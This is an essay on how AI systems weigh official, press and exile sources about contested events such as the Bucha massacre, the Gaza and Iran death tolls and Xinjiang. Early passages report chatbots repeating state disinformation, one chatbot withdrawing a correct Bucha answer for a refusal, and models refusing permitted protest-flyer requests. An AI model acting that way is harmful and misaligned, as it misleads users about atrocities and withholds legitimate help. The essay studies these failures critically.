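Samokhodskyi reports Alice's result as 86%, but this is six answers out of seven, so it is less precise than it sounds. Even if he had drawn the questions at random, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%. He chose them because they concern known Russian disinformation, so the figure doesn't measure how Alice answers questions about the war in general. DeepSeek's 29% is two answers out of seven, and one different answer would have changed it by 14 points.

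In the audit's most informative exchange, Samokhodskyi asked Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice began to display a correct reply attributing the massacre to Russian forces, then replaced it with a refusal, which he recorded on video. So Alice could produce the true account, and something in the service removed it before most users could have read it. A lack of good Russian-language training text explains this removal much less well than it explains the endorsements.

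Samokhodskyi calls this deliberate censorship, which is plausible, but *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* states that the audit's aim was "not to prove intent or infer causality". The EU funded the research, and Policy Genome offers custom audits to clients. The January audit came before Russia's new AI law, so it shows how a Russian company behaved under the older speech laws and the political pressure around them.

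Samokhodskyi judged 86 to 95% of the four Western systems' answers accurate and found false balance in 5 to 19%. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes one case, in which Grok called the question of who provoked the conflict "highly contentious". Samokhodskyi is right that Russia's invasion is an established fact. But who provoked the conflict is also a question of motives and causes, so another evaluator might have scored that answer less harshly. Grok's answer about the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 was better because it included both Russia's denials and the investigators' refutation of them.

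### From local people to local authorities

If everything Said, Bennett and Fricker argued is right, and foreign reporters miss a lot and give poor people too little credit, then an AI system should give more weight to what the factory workers say. This supports trusting the emergency office's figure only if the office passes on what the workers know. A government that controls the press can stop the workers from contradicting the office, which gives us reason to doubt that the office does so.

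Pan and Xu drew some of their questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, including protests. People who were there had posted about these events, so a model that avoids the topic leaves out local testimony to follow local law. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was "no official information" in China indicating that he was one. The answer gave weight only to the state, although Wei and the people who knew him are also Chinese.

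Masmoudi's complaint has the same gap, because his figures on the news agencies could all be right without making Tunisian state radio a good guide to events in Tunisia. In 1979 he could speak for a one-party state that controlled much of its own press.

Controlled media can also mislead by choosing among honest witnesses. A state television crew might interview forty residents, of whom thirty say that far more than eleven people died and ten say that eleven sounds right, and then air only four of the ten. Those four are local and sincere, but if the crew could have found four such people whatever the true toll, their appearance is no evidence of how many people died.

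Some residents who agree with the government will have seen the rescue and found the official count credible, so the system should not assume that they are frightened or lying. Fricker warns against dismissing people in this way because of where they live. The system should instead consider how their words reached the public. A resident's support for the official figure is stronger evidence when given to an exile reporter who would have preferred a higher one than when given on state television.

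A rule to follow local law can make a system defer to a government that is foreign to the place in question. Bucha is in Ukraine, and the people who saw what happened there are mostly Ukrainians, but Alice's answers favored the government of Russia, where Yandex operates. DeepSeek's answer to a question about Bucha included the unprompted statement that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to the think tank CEPA's discussion of a test by Estonia's foreign intelligence service.

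A developer who accepts the argument from local knowledge still has a lot to do, even without taking the further step of deferring to the authorities. The system should search in the local language and not drop the town paper just because nobody has rated it. It should look for accounts from relatives, hospital staff and neighbours, including through exile media, whose sources often still live in the country. It should also use official records where officials have the best access, such as for the number of bodies they have identified. But none of this is a reason to prefer the emergency office to the hospital worker when they disagree about how many people died.

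### Obeying a law without repeating a falsehood

A law against publishing the figure forty-three doesn't make eleven the correct figure. A company that decides to stay in the country can therefore withhold the answer and say that the law requires it to. Google's censored Chinese search engine, launched in 2006, similarly told users when it had removed results. Google stopped censoring results in 2010 and moved the service to Hong Kong. Users who see such a notice still don't have the figure, but they know to look elsewhere.

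Authorities may not accept silence. In 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging political questions (The Moscow Times, 2024). If a law requires an AI system to assert a false death toll, the company has to weigh the value of its other services against the harm of misleading people about how many died. Some companies may still decide to stay in the country, but they would be staying for market access, and they should not present the official figure to users as local knowledge.

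The argument for following a country's law also applies only within that country, but models often behave the same way elsewhere. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten models from six developers, including Meta, for flyers and poems that criticised governments. It sent the requests from Australia. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about governments that restrict speech and 14% of those about permissive ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it declined to write a protest flyer.

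No Thai law required the models to refuse a user in Australia. The Board could not determine why they did, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Some refusals may have been meant to protect protesters, and refusing to write a flyer is different from getting a death toll wrong. Still, the gap shows that systems from democratic countries can extend a restrictive government's reach when no law requires them to.

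Developers can undo some of the censorship in Chinese AI models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes researchers asking two models about detention camps for Uyghurs. One of DeepSeek's open models answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. A model that other developers had derived from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

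The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or government request has shaped an answer, and to name the jurisdiction. The system might then tell users in the country where the factory fire happened that local law prevents it from giving unofficial casualty figures. A user in Australia should get the exile channel's report as well as the official count, with the evidence for each.

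## How accurate each kind of source has proved

People who rate outlets assume that accuracy is a lasting trait of an outlet, while people who weigh each claim expect it to vary with the subject and the source's interests and access. The other two views also depend on how accurate sources are. A user who reads "officials say eleven" has to guess how often such officials are right about deaths, and a developer who defers to the authorities is betting that they usually are.

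Some evidence comes from cases where someone later checked a source against separate information. If accuracy is a lasting trait, a source's errors should be spread fairly evenly across the subjects it covers, but if accuracy varies by subject, the errors should cluster where the source has a motive to distort and outsiders can't check. Researchers and editors mostly check where they already suspect a fault, so these cases show how sources go wrong but not how often they do.

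### Growth figures and satellite light

Governments can overstate economic growth, but they can't easily fake the light that satellites record at night. Growing economies generally give off more light, so the economist Luis Martinez used it to check official statistics. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares growth in light with growth in reported GDP, the value of everything a country produces. The data covered 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary of the paper by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

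The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, which turns a true 2% into 2.7%. If that continued for twenty years, an autocracy whose economy had grown by 49% would report 70%.

In an interview, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said that autocratic governments avoid inflating economic figures that others can verify, such as international trade. They inflate public investment and government consumption, which no foreign partner records independently. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), an earlier draft, also found a bigger gap in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. The same statistical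 office can therefore be trustworthy on exports and untrustworthy on state spending in the same year, which is hard to express in a single rating.

The 35% is an average, so it can't be used to correct any one country's figure. Roger shows in *Blinded by the Light?* that the relationship between light and growth varies substantially between countries, and argues that this undermines using one slope for all of them. Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development. But the method also requires someone to judge which countries are autocracies, and he used scores from Freedom House, an American organisation.

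The study took its GDP figures from the World Bank, which gets them largely from national governments. An AI system that cites the World Bank for an autocracy's growth may treat the government's own figure as independent international evidence.

### The Gaza death counts

Two studies have used other methods to estimate the deaths in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and both found the Gaza Health Ministry's count too low. The ministry belongs to a government run by Hamas, and Israel has questioned its counts for that reason. A high toll would damage Israel's reputation, so anyone applying the lesson of the growth figures would have expected the ministry to inflate its count.

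*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used capture-recapture analysis, which estimates how many deaths are missing from all the available lists from how much those lists overlap. Suppose a hospital's list of people killed at a factory has 20 names, a relatives' list has 15, and 10 names are on both. The hospital's list includes 10 of the relatives' 15 names, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all the dead, then 30 people died, five more than the 25 named on the two lists combined.

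This simple version assumes the lists are independent. If the relatives had copied names from the hospital, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If families who had dealt with the hospital saw no need to report the death again, the estimate would be too high. Jamaluddine and colleagues used three lists: the ministry's hospital records, its online survey and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models, each allowing for different links between the lists, and averaged the results.

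The estimate was 64,260 deaths from injury by 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry's count, roughly 38,000, was 41% lower. Even if the true toll was at the bottom of the interval, the count omitted about three deaths in ten. The estimate's weak point is that two of the three lists used to produce it came from the ministry. A false name on only one list would reduce the overlap between the lists and raise the estimate.

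The Gaza Mortality Survey did not use the ministry's records. Interviewers from a Palestinian polling organisation visited 2,000 households over seven days from 30 December 2024 and asked who in the household had been killed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026). Spagat, an economist, and his co-authors estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, when the ministry had reported about 49,000. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) puts the ministry's shortfall at 34.7%. The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, which the ministry's war toll is not meant to include.

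In both studies the gap between the estimate and the ministry's count is about 26,000, although the second covers six more months. Taken at face value, this means that most of the deaths the ministry missed were early in the war, and that it roughly kept up afterwards. The margins of error are too wide to be sure, but this fits Spagat's assessment of the ministry's published lists. *Tracking Gaza's war death toll* (Spagat, 2024) called the list covering deaths up to August 2024 a significant improvement on those from January to April, which critics had faulted for inconsistent and incomplete data. The quality of the ministry's records thus changed considerably within a year, under the same government.

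In June 2026 the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that had published it. One of the nine interviewing teams covered only 8% of the sample but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports that location data suggested teams had kept to main roads, sometimes surveyed the same area repeatedly and left their assigned areas. The war had also split up families, so two households could each have reported the same death.

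These are serious criticisms, and the first is easy to test roughly. Without the suspect team, the survey would have 293 deaths from 92% of the sample. Ignoring the survey's weights, that reduces the estimate from 75,200 to about 61,000, which is still well above 49,000. Double counting and poorly chosen streets are harder to correct for. Other errors lowered the estimate. Interviewers couldn't enter active combat zones, as the German broadcaster DW noted, and they couldn't interview households with no survivors. Spagat (2025) rejected DellaPergola's objections to a preliminary version as "error-laden", but that reply came before the new analysis of the teams.

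The ministry's lists also included people who should not have been on them. Euronews (2025) reported that about 3,400 names from the lists of August and October 2024 were missing from the March 2025 list, which raised suspicions that the death toll had been inflated. A ministry official told Sky News that many of these people had died naturally, according to JNS's *Gaza official admits natural deaths listed as war fatalities*. Others were alive in prison. Firstpost's *Gaza health ministry removes thousands of names from official war casualty list* explains that until October 2024 the ministry listed names families had submitted through an online form without waiting for a judicial committee to confirm them. Spagat said this lowered his opinion of the earlier lists.

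Carelessness seems a better explanation than fraud. Of the 1,852 names taken off the October list, 59% were women, children or elderly people, according to The Algemeiner's *Gaza Health Ministry Revises War Death Toll, Removes Nearly 2,000 Names* (2025), which is close to their share of the dead in both studies (59% and 56%). Someone padding the list to make the war look crueller would probably have added a higher share of these groups. Iraq Body Count's *Gaza’s victim details and victim deniers* examined 881 people supposedly missing from the list and found 100 of them still on it, mostly with a changed ID number. JNS puts all the removals since the start of the war at 3,952. Even if every one of those names had been listed by mistake, they would make up only about 8% of the 49,000.

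More recent checks of the Gaza health ministry's list of deaths have been favourable. *Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry's Official Palestinian Death Count* reports that the researcher Gabriel Epstein, who examined the list for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, found complete entries with verified ID numbers in 99.91% of cases. A valid ID number shows that a person existed but doesn't show how they died. The medical charity MSF (2025) provides some evidence on cause of death from a survey of its staff's families. Most of the violent deaths it recorded were on the ministry's list, and none of the non-violent ones were, though MSF warns that its staff don't represent Gaza's population. In January 2026, a senior Israeli officer also told Israeli media that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate. His statement went against his own side's case, and the army later said that it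 did not reflect official data.

Not everything the ministry says is this reliable. On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and soon gave a toll of 471. US intelligence put the deaths at 100 to 300, probably near the low end, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a kind that Palestinian armed groups use. *The New York Times* later said its first reports had relied too heavily on Hamas' claims. The American estimate came from Israel's main ally, and nobody has published a full list of the dead. Still, the ministry's count that night, made before anybody had time to match bodies with ID numbers, looks much less accurate than its lists of named people. The ministry also doesn't separate fighters from civilians, so even a reliable total doesn't show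 how many of the dead were fighters, a number Hamas has an interest in hiding.

### Attacks and killings that never reach the news

Researchers also need a good count of what happened to judge the press. The political scientist Nils Weidmann found one in the logs of insurgent attacks that American and allied forces kept for their own use in Afghanistan. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), he checked which of these attacks had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

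This can produce false findings. In the news data, phone coverage seemed to increase insurgent violence. In the military records, which list nearly all attacks, it had no effect. As Weidmann (2015) explained in a summary of the article, researchers relying on the news would see "peace" where violence had gone unreported. The problem shrinks for large attacks, since one that kills twenty people gets into the news with or without a phone signal.

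What the press did report was fairly accurate. In a companion study that Weidmann described for the political science site Good Authority, he matched 1,077 deadly clashes from 2008 and 2009 in press reports and military records. The casualty figures agreed in about half the cases, and where they differed, the press figures were not systematically higher or lower. That is good evidence against the idea that reporters inflate death tolls for effect. The press was less accurate about locations. Only about half its reports placed the event within 15 kilometres of the military's coordinates. Errors were larger where fewer people lived, and larger for gunfights than for roadside bombs, which leave physical traces that witnesses can see.

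The military's log has its own weaknesses. Weidmann acknowledges that soldiers might record dead civilians as insurgents, though he expects the total to be more reliable. The matched events were also fights between the Taliban and foreign forces, and the foreign forces had less to hide about those fights than they would about an air strike on a village.

In Afghanistan the main obstacle was access. In a 2015 article, the political scientists Matthew Baum and Yuri Zhukov studied how political pressure affected coverage of the 2011 Libyan uprising in newspapers from 113 countries. Papers in non-democracies underreported protests and other peaceful action by the government's opponents, largely ignored government atrocities and overreported rebel atrocities, while papers in democracies showed the opposite pattern.

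The second finding is more uncomfortable for a developer who plans to rely on the free press. Several of those democracies were bombing the Libyan government's forces at the time. Baum and Zhukov also suggest that free newspapers have a commercial reason to prefer dramatic events that threaten the existing order. Nobody has a complete record of what happened in Libya in 2011, so the study is better evidence of how far the two groups of papers differed than of how far each was from the truth. But it suggests that using a hundred papers from democracies won't cancel out a slant they share.

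Guatemala shows how fear can shut down local reporting. Christian Davenport and Patrick Ball (2002) compared how newspapers, human rights groups' documents and interviews with witnesses recorded killings by the Guatemalan state between 1977 and 1995. The newspapers concentrated on the cities, while the interviews recorded much more of the violence in the countryside. By the early 1980s, death squads had murdered many journalists. An earlier report by Ball and two colleagues found that press coverage of the killings almost disappeared in those years, just as the army's campaign in the Mayan highlands reached its peak.

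An AI system that learned about Guatemala from the newspapers of the time would mistake some of the worst years for some of the calmest. It would need the interviews to correct this, and many of them took place more than a decade after the killings. Witnesses may get dates wrong after that long, and the interviews, like the newspapers, omit victims who left no surviving family. But the interviews' errors and the newspapers' silence have different causes, so it is useful to compare the two sources.

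### Iraq's weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, leading American newspapers published many reports that Saddam Hussein's government had or was building banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles beyond some old chemical shells, and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

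In May 2004 *The New York Times* published a note about its coverage. Its editors had found several instances of coverage that was "not as rigorous as it should have been" and had let doubtful claims stand unchallenged. One article, from September 2002, said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Days later, *Times* reporters learned that American intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes' purpose, but the paper put this deep in an article on an inside page. Another article, from December 2001, carried an Iraqi defector's account of secret weapons sites. American officials took him back to Iraq in 2004, but he couldn't lead them to any evidence.

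The note also describes why the claims looked well supported. Many came from Iraqi exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Reporters checked the claims with American officials, who also wanted a war and eagerly confirmed them. But some of the same exiles had also been giving information to the government, so a reader who saw a defector's story and an official's confirmation could easily have counted the same source twice.

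Access to top officials seems to have made coverage less accurate. Reporters for Knight Ridder, a chain of mostly regional American papers, published sceptical articles throughout the same months. They relied more on intelligence and military specialists below the top level, who doubted the case for war. A rating system at the time would almost certainly have ranked *The New York Times* above most of Knight Ridder's papers, and in general that ranking would have been right.

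Iraq's government, meanwhile, had declared to the United Nations in December 2002, in some 12,000 pages, that it had no banned weapons. The dictatorship was right on this central point, on which the best American newspapers were wrong. This does little to show that Iraqi state media were reliable, because a routine denial is almost no evidence either way. An AI system in 2002 would have been right to discount the denial, but wrong to treat it as a sign that Iraq had the weapons. Better evidence came from the UN inspectors, who returned in November 2002 and by March 2003 had visited many of the suspected sites without finding active programmes.

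### What CNN left out

CNN failed in Iraq by not reporting some of what it knew about Saddam Hussein's rule. Its chief news executive, Eason Jordan, disclosed this in *The New York Times* in April 2003, two days after Baghdad fell. He had made thirteen trips to Baghdad in twelve years, partly to persuade the government to let CNN's bureau stay open.

In the mid-1990s the secret police abducted one of CNN's Iraqi cameramen and tortured him with electric shocks for weeks because he wouldn't say that Eason Jordan, a CNN executive, worked for the CIA. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son Uday told Jordan that he meant to kill two brothers-in-law who had defected. They later returned to Iraq and were killed within days. Jordan said that CNN couldn't report these events without endangering Iraqis, above all its own staff.

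That is a strong reason, and outsiders can't know how many lives the silence saved. Critics replied that CNN could have closed the bureau, or at least told viewers it was reporting under threat. Its reports from Baghdad may all have been true, but viewers who trusted them got too mild a picture of the government. Checking those reports would not have revealed the stories CNN withheld. The harassment of correspondents' local staff in China today gives foreign newsrooms the same kind of reason to hold back, though it doesn't show that any of them has done so.

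### A Chinese finding that the WHO passed on

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of a new coronavirus in Wuhan. Six days later Zhong Nanshan, a leading Chinese doctor, said on state television that the virus was passing between people. By the end of the month, Chinese researchers had analysed the first 425 confirmed cases and concluded in *The New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since mid-December.

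The WHO accurately reported what the Chinese authorities had said and attributed it to them, but its sentence still misled many readers, who took it as the WHO's own view that the virus wasn't spreading. "No clear evidence" may mean that investigators looked hard and found nothing, or that they had barely looked. At that stage China had counted only 41 cases and had few test kits, so the absence of clear evidence meant little.

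The WHO knew more than it put in the tweet. On the same day, Maria Van Kerkhove, one of its epidemiologists, told reporters that there might have been limited transmission between people, mainly within families. The WHO had already advised health workers to take precautions against infection from patients. An AI system that found only the tweet would have passed on the Chinese authorities' finding under the WHO's name. If it had also found Van Kerkhove's remarks, it could have told users that the question was open and that some experts suspected the virus was spreading between people.

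Some Chinese sources were also right in this case. At the end of December, doctors in Wuhan warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours. Local people had the correct information first, and the local authorities hindered its spread.

### Exile reports

Exiles' best-documented success is probably their reporting on mass detention in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service, staffed largely by Uyghur exiles in Washington, began reporting on "re-education" camps in 2017. Its reporters telephoned police stations and village offices there to ask about the detentions. In January 2018 it quoted a local security official as saying that about 120,000 people were detained in Kashgar prefecture alone.

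A Chinese delegate told a UN committee that August that there were no re-education centres. In October the regional government changed its rules to give a legal basis to what it called vocational training centres. Satellite images, government construction tenders and leaked internal documents later showed guarded compounds where staff were instructed to lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes. This evidence confirmed that the camps existed, but not the figure of 120,000. The US government funded Radio Free Asia, so a rule to discount outlets funded by foreign governments would have discounted the earliest good reporting on the camps. The reports deserved more credit because they came from policemen and officials describing what their own side was doing.

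The most damaging failure involved the Iraqi defectors, but they were sources for newspapers that exiles did not run. Exile outlets have had failures too. In April 2020 Daily NK, a website in Seoul with North Korean defectors on its staff, reported that Kim Jong Un had undergone a heart procedure, citing a source inside the country. CNN then reported that the United States was looking into intelligence that Kim was in grave danger. Ji Seong-ho, a defector who had just won a seat in South Korea's parliament, said he was 99% sure that Kim was dead. On 2 May North Korean state media published pictures of Kim opening a fertiliser factory. South Korea's intelligence agency said it saw no sign of heart surgery, and Ji apologised.

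Daily NK had not said that Kim was dead. The story grew as people who knew less repeated it. But the exile site had published a detailed medical claim about the most closely guarded man in the country, and a foreign government's agency contradicted it within weeks, though nobody outside North Korea can rule out some other illness. Reports from the same network on rice prices in North Korean markets are much safer to rely on, because many traders can see the prices and more than one source can confirm them.

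An exile outlet can be right that an event happened but unreliable on its scale. In September 2007 Myanmar's army put down protests led by Buddhist monks. Undercover reporters for the Democratic Voice of Burma, an exile broadcaster then based in Oslo, filmed the crackdown and smuggled out footage that stations around the world used. The broadcaster also estimated that 138 people had died. The government eventually acknowledged 15 deaths, and the UN's human rights investigator, Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro, reported at least 31 after visiting that November. His figure was a minimum from a short, closely watched visit, so it doesn't prove the broadcaster's estimate wrong, but the footage was much better evidence than the estimate.

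### Omission and invention

Authorities leave deaths out more often than they make up events. *Strategic Reporting*, a mathematical model of how governments disclose violence, shows why silence can be a stable policy. Depending on the conditions, a government's best course may be to disclose its illegitimate violence truthfully, never to admit any, or to admit some and conceal the rest. One of the model's two examples is the American drone programme. In 2016 the US government said that its strikes outside war zones had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants since 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, working largely from press and local reports, estimated between 380 and 801. Those reports may include fighters whom witnesses called civilians, but a gap that large is a good reason to treat Washington's figure as a minimum, as one would a similar figure from Beijing.

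Governments do invent flattering numbers when they can do so without witnesses, as with public investment in autocracies. They also invent claims about their enemies. Gaza's health ministry is hard to fit under any rule, because it wrongly listed some people as dead but missed far more, even though it had a political interest in a high total. Its hospitals were collapsing and many of the dead were under rubble, and this lack of access seems to have affected the count more than the political motive did. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

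Newspapers and wire services seldom make up casualties, but they miss events in places that are hard to reach or dangerous to write about. Their worst false stories tend to start with a source who has a stake in the story and whose claims they fail to challenge. Håvard Hegre, who co-wrote the Gaza survey, told PRIO, his research institute in Oslo, that the best conflict databases systematically undercount deaths because they record only those known for certain. A low figure from a careful source may therefore mean only that few deaths could be verified.

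Exile outlets often have good reason to publish what the censor removed, so they report things other outlets leave out. Their errors more often involve a number or a secret that came from one person whom nobody else can reach.

Reliability ratings catch false reports better than omissions, because raters mostly judge what an outlet has published. A fact-checker can catch a false report about Kim Jong Un's heart, but a newspaper that prints nothing about a massacre has made no false claim to check. An AI system that learns outlets' reliability from their published errors will therefore tend to overrate those that leave out news, which in a country with controlled media are usually the ones the authorities allow to operate.

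## A worked case: the death toll in Iran, January 2026

Protests over the economy began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 and grew into a nationwide movement against the Islamic Republic. The authorities shut down the internet across Iran at about ten in the evening on 8 January. Security forces killed more people on 8 and 9 January than on any other days of the protests, but the number remains unsettled. Published totals range from about 3,100 to 36,500, and an AI system could find a respectable source for either figure.

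### The figures in January

A rights group normally checks a reported death by phoning the family and the hospital and comparing their accounts with photographs or documents. The shutdown made most of this impossible. Some videos and accounts got out through Starlink satellite equipment, which is illegal in Iran, and Iranians could phone abroad again from 13 January, according to *Country bulletin Iran*, a UK Home Office document. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that rights groups also faced manipulated content and threats against their sources. A doctor who got through could describe one ward, but a group abroad could not compare one hospital's list with another's, or tell whether a body moved from a hospital to a morgue had been counted twice.

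On 13 January Iran International, an exile channel whose funding is disputed, reported that at least 12,000 people had died. It cited sources close to the Supreme National Security Council, in the president's office and in the Revolutionary Guards, as well as doctors and families. The law professor Maryam Jamshidi, in *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?*, objects that the channel spent only two days on its review and did not explain how it checked its sources' accounts. Jamshidi also opposed the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February, and thinks the high figures helped to justify it.

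A day later, Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, reported that at least 3,428 protesters had been killed (*At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*, 2026). The group said it included only cases it had verified directly or through two independent sources, with support from hospital and morgue documents. But nearly all of the figure seems to have come from inside the government. Health Ministry sources told the group that about 3,500 people had died between 8 and 12 January. The group subtracted 121 members of the security forces and judiciary whose deaths state media had reported, which left 3,379. Only 49 deaths came from other sources. Subtracting an exact number from a rounded one also made the total look more precise than it was.

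On 18 January an Iranian official told Reuters anonymously that the authorities had verified at least 5,000 deaths, about 500 of them in the security forces, according to The New Arab's *How many people have been killed in the Iran protests?* (2026). Three days later the government published a lower total of 3,117. It described 2,427 of the dead as martyrs and 690 as terrorists.

Meanwhile, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) was adding deaths to its count as it confirmed them. HRANA belongs to a group that has accepted money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. HRANA's count rose from 3,766 on 18 January to 4,902 a few days later. By 27 January it had reached 6,126, made up of 5,777 protesters, 86 minors, 214 members of the security forces and 49 bystanders, according to Al-Monitor's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over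 6,000* (2026). HRANA was still investigating another 17,091 possible deaths.

The highest figures appeared in the same week. On 25 January *Time*, which the software billionaire Marc Benioff owns, reported that about 30,000 people could have died on 8 and 9 January alone. It cited two senior Health Ministry officials and a hospital count of 30,304 from Amir Parasta, an eye surgeon in Germany. The same day, Iran International raised its figure to more than 36,500, citing government reports it had seen. Two days later *The Guardian*, which belongs to a British trust, quoted a network of doctors inside Iran who thought the toll could exceed 30,000.

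### Lists of names

In February the argument moved from totals to names, which others can check. The president's office published 2,986 names on 1 February and later raised the number to 3,038. On 3 February Iran International said it had a list of 6,634. Later that month HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* gave a total of 7,007 for the first fifty days: 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians and 207 members of state forces. HRANA withholds some names to protect families and witnesses, and it describes the total as a minimum.

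Iran Human Rights suspended its count in mid-January because it could not check reports reliably. Radio Farda, the Persian service of a US-funded broadcaster, reported that the group published a list of more than 4,200 people killed in September, after months of matching sources and verifying identities. The list is considerably better than the group's January figure because other people can examine the names without relying on the Health Ministry's leaked total.

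| Source | Figure in January | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117, including security forces | 3,038 names published |
| Iran Human Rights | 3,428 protesters | More than 4,200 names, September |
| HRANA | 6,126, including security forces | 7,007 documented, 4,555 of them publicly named; 11,744 more under review in February |
| Iran International | 12,000, then 36,500 for 8 and 9 January | 6,634 names by its own account |
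| Parasta | 30,304 hospital deaths | An estimate of 33,130, with no names |
| Doctors quoted in *The Guardian* | Possibly more than 30,000 | Still an estimate, with no list of names |

The figure of 4,555 public names comes from *A Name-Based Reckoning* by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), a Washington group that favours diplomacy with Tehran. NIAC subtracts the government's count of 3,117 from HRANA's 4,555 and finds 1,438 additional people. But the government has named only 3,038, so at least 1,517 people on HRANA's list must be missing from the official one. The number is higher if some people on the official list are not on HRANA's.

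Iran International says that fewer than 100 of its 6,634 names were among the government's first 2,986. If both lists are accurate and the channel matched them correctly, more than 9,500 people died. But the overlap looks too small to be right. Simple capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between lists, would give more than 198,000 deaths, several times the highest figure anyone has offered. Perhaps the government left out people whose families had spoken to exile media, or the channel failed to recognise many names that were on both lists. HRANA complained that the official list gave no time or place of death, which makes people with common names hard to tell apart.

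HRANA's cases under review should be added to its confirmed deaths only with care, even as an upper estimate (18,751), because many of them may never be confirmed. Between 27 January and the February report, the number under review fell by 5,347 while the confirmed total rose by only 881. At most about one in six of the cases that left the review became a new confirmed death, perhaps because many were duplicates. The remaining cases may be better documented, so the same rate may not apply to them.

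The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission has not settled the number either. On 21 September its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Council that the 3,038 names on the official list were already a horrifying number and that the actual toll "may be significantly higher", as transcribed in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images and 75 documents from the Iranian government, but Iran had not let it in and the war had disrupted its access to information. It reported at least 221 children killed, close to HRANA's 236. It was more definite about who did the killing, concluding that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that the government had committed crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

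### What the government admitted

The official toll is partly a statement against interest. After days of blaming foreign agents for riots, the government admitted that more than 3,000 people had died, and then named nearly all of them. This makes it very likely that at least that many died.

But the government said that "rioters" had killed most of them, and that these victims were members of the security forces and innocent bystanders. Their deaths supported its claim that terrorists had attacked the country, so a high number of these "martyrs" was less embarrassing than it first appears. The New Arab cites a Human Rights Watch report that the authorities pressed families to either say their relatives had belonged to the Basij, a state militia, and had died at protesters' hands, or pay large sums for the bodies. An AI system can therefore treat the official list as good evidence that these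 people died, but give very little weight to its division of them into martyrs and terrorists.

The list is even weaker evidence that nobody else died. The official who spoke to Reuters had already given a figure at least 1,900 higher. HRANA has since published about 1,500 more names than the government. Even if a tenth of HRANA's public names were wrong, about 4,100 would remain.

Some criticisms of the official figure are weak. Iran International's *Iran’s repeated use of 3,117 fuels doubts about official statistics* (2026) points out that the same number has appeared in unrelated Iranian statistics, including health data, and that multiples of 1,039 (a third of 3,117) have appeared in Covid figures. But anyone who searches years of statistics for a particular four-digit number will probably find it somewhere, and allowing multiples makes a match more likely. The channel also complained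 that the government had released no names, but that objection no longer applied five days later.

### Where the figures of 30,000 came from

At least three of the high figures in the press came from Parasta. In mid-January he gave *The Sunday Times* an estimate of 16,500 to 18,000 deaths, and he later spoke to *Time* and Sky News. *Updated Working Paper* (Parasta, 2026) explains the later numbers. It appears under his name on a website associated with a party that supports Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. Jamshidi could not confirm that Parasta wrote it. However, the paper lists 25,654 hospital deaths across sixteen cities and 4,650 in other cities, for a total of 30,304, exactly the number in *Time*.

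The paper then estimates a national total. It replaces the 4,650 with 30% of Tehran's deaths, or 2,506, because that figure is lower. This gives 28,160. It assumes that hospital counts missed 15% of all deaths, so it divides by 0.85 to reach 33,130. These assumptions are rough, but more than three-quarters of the estimate comes directly from the sixteen cities' hospital counts. If those counts are right, the toll was enormous even if the 15% is wrong.

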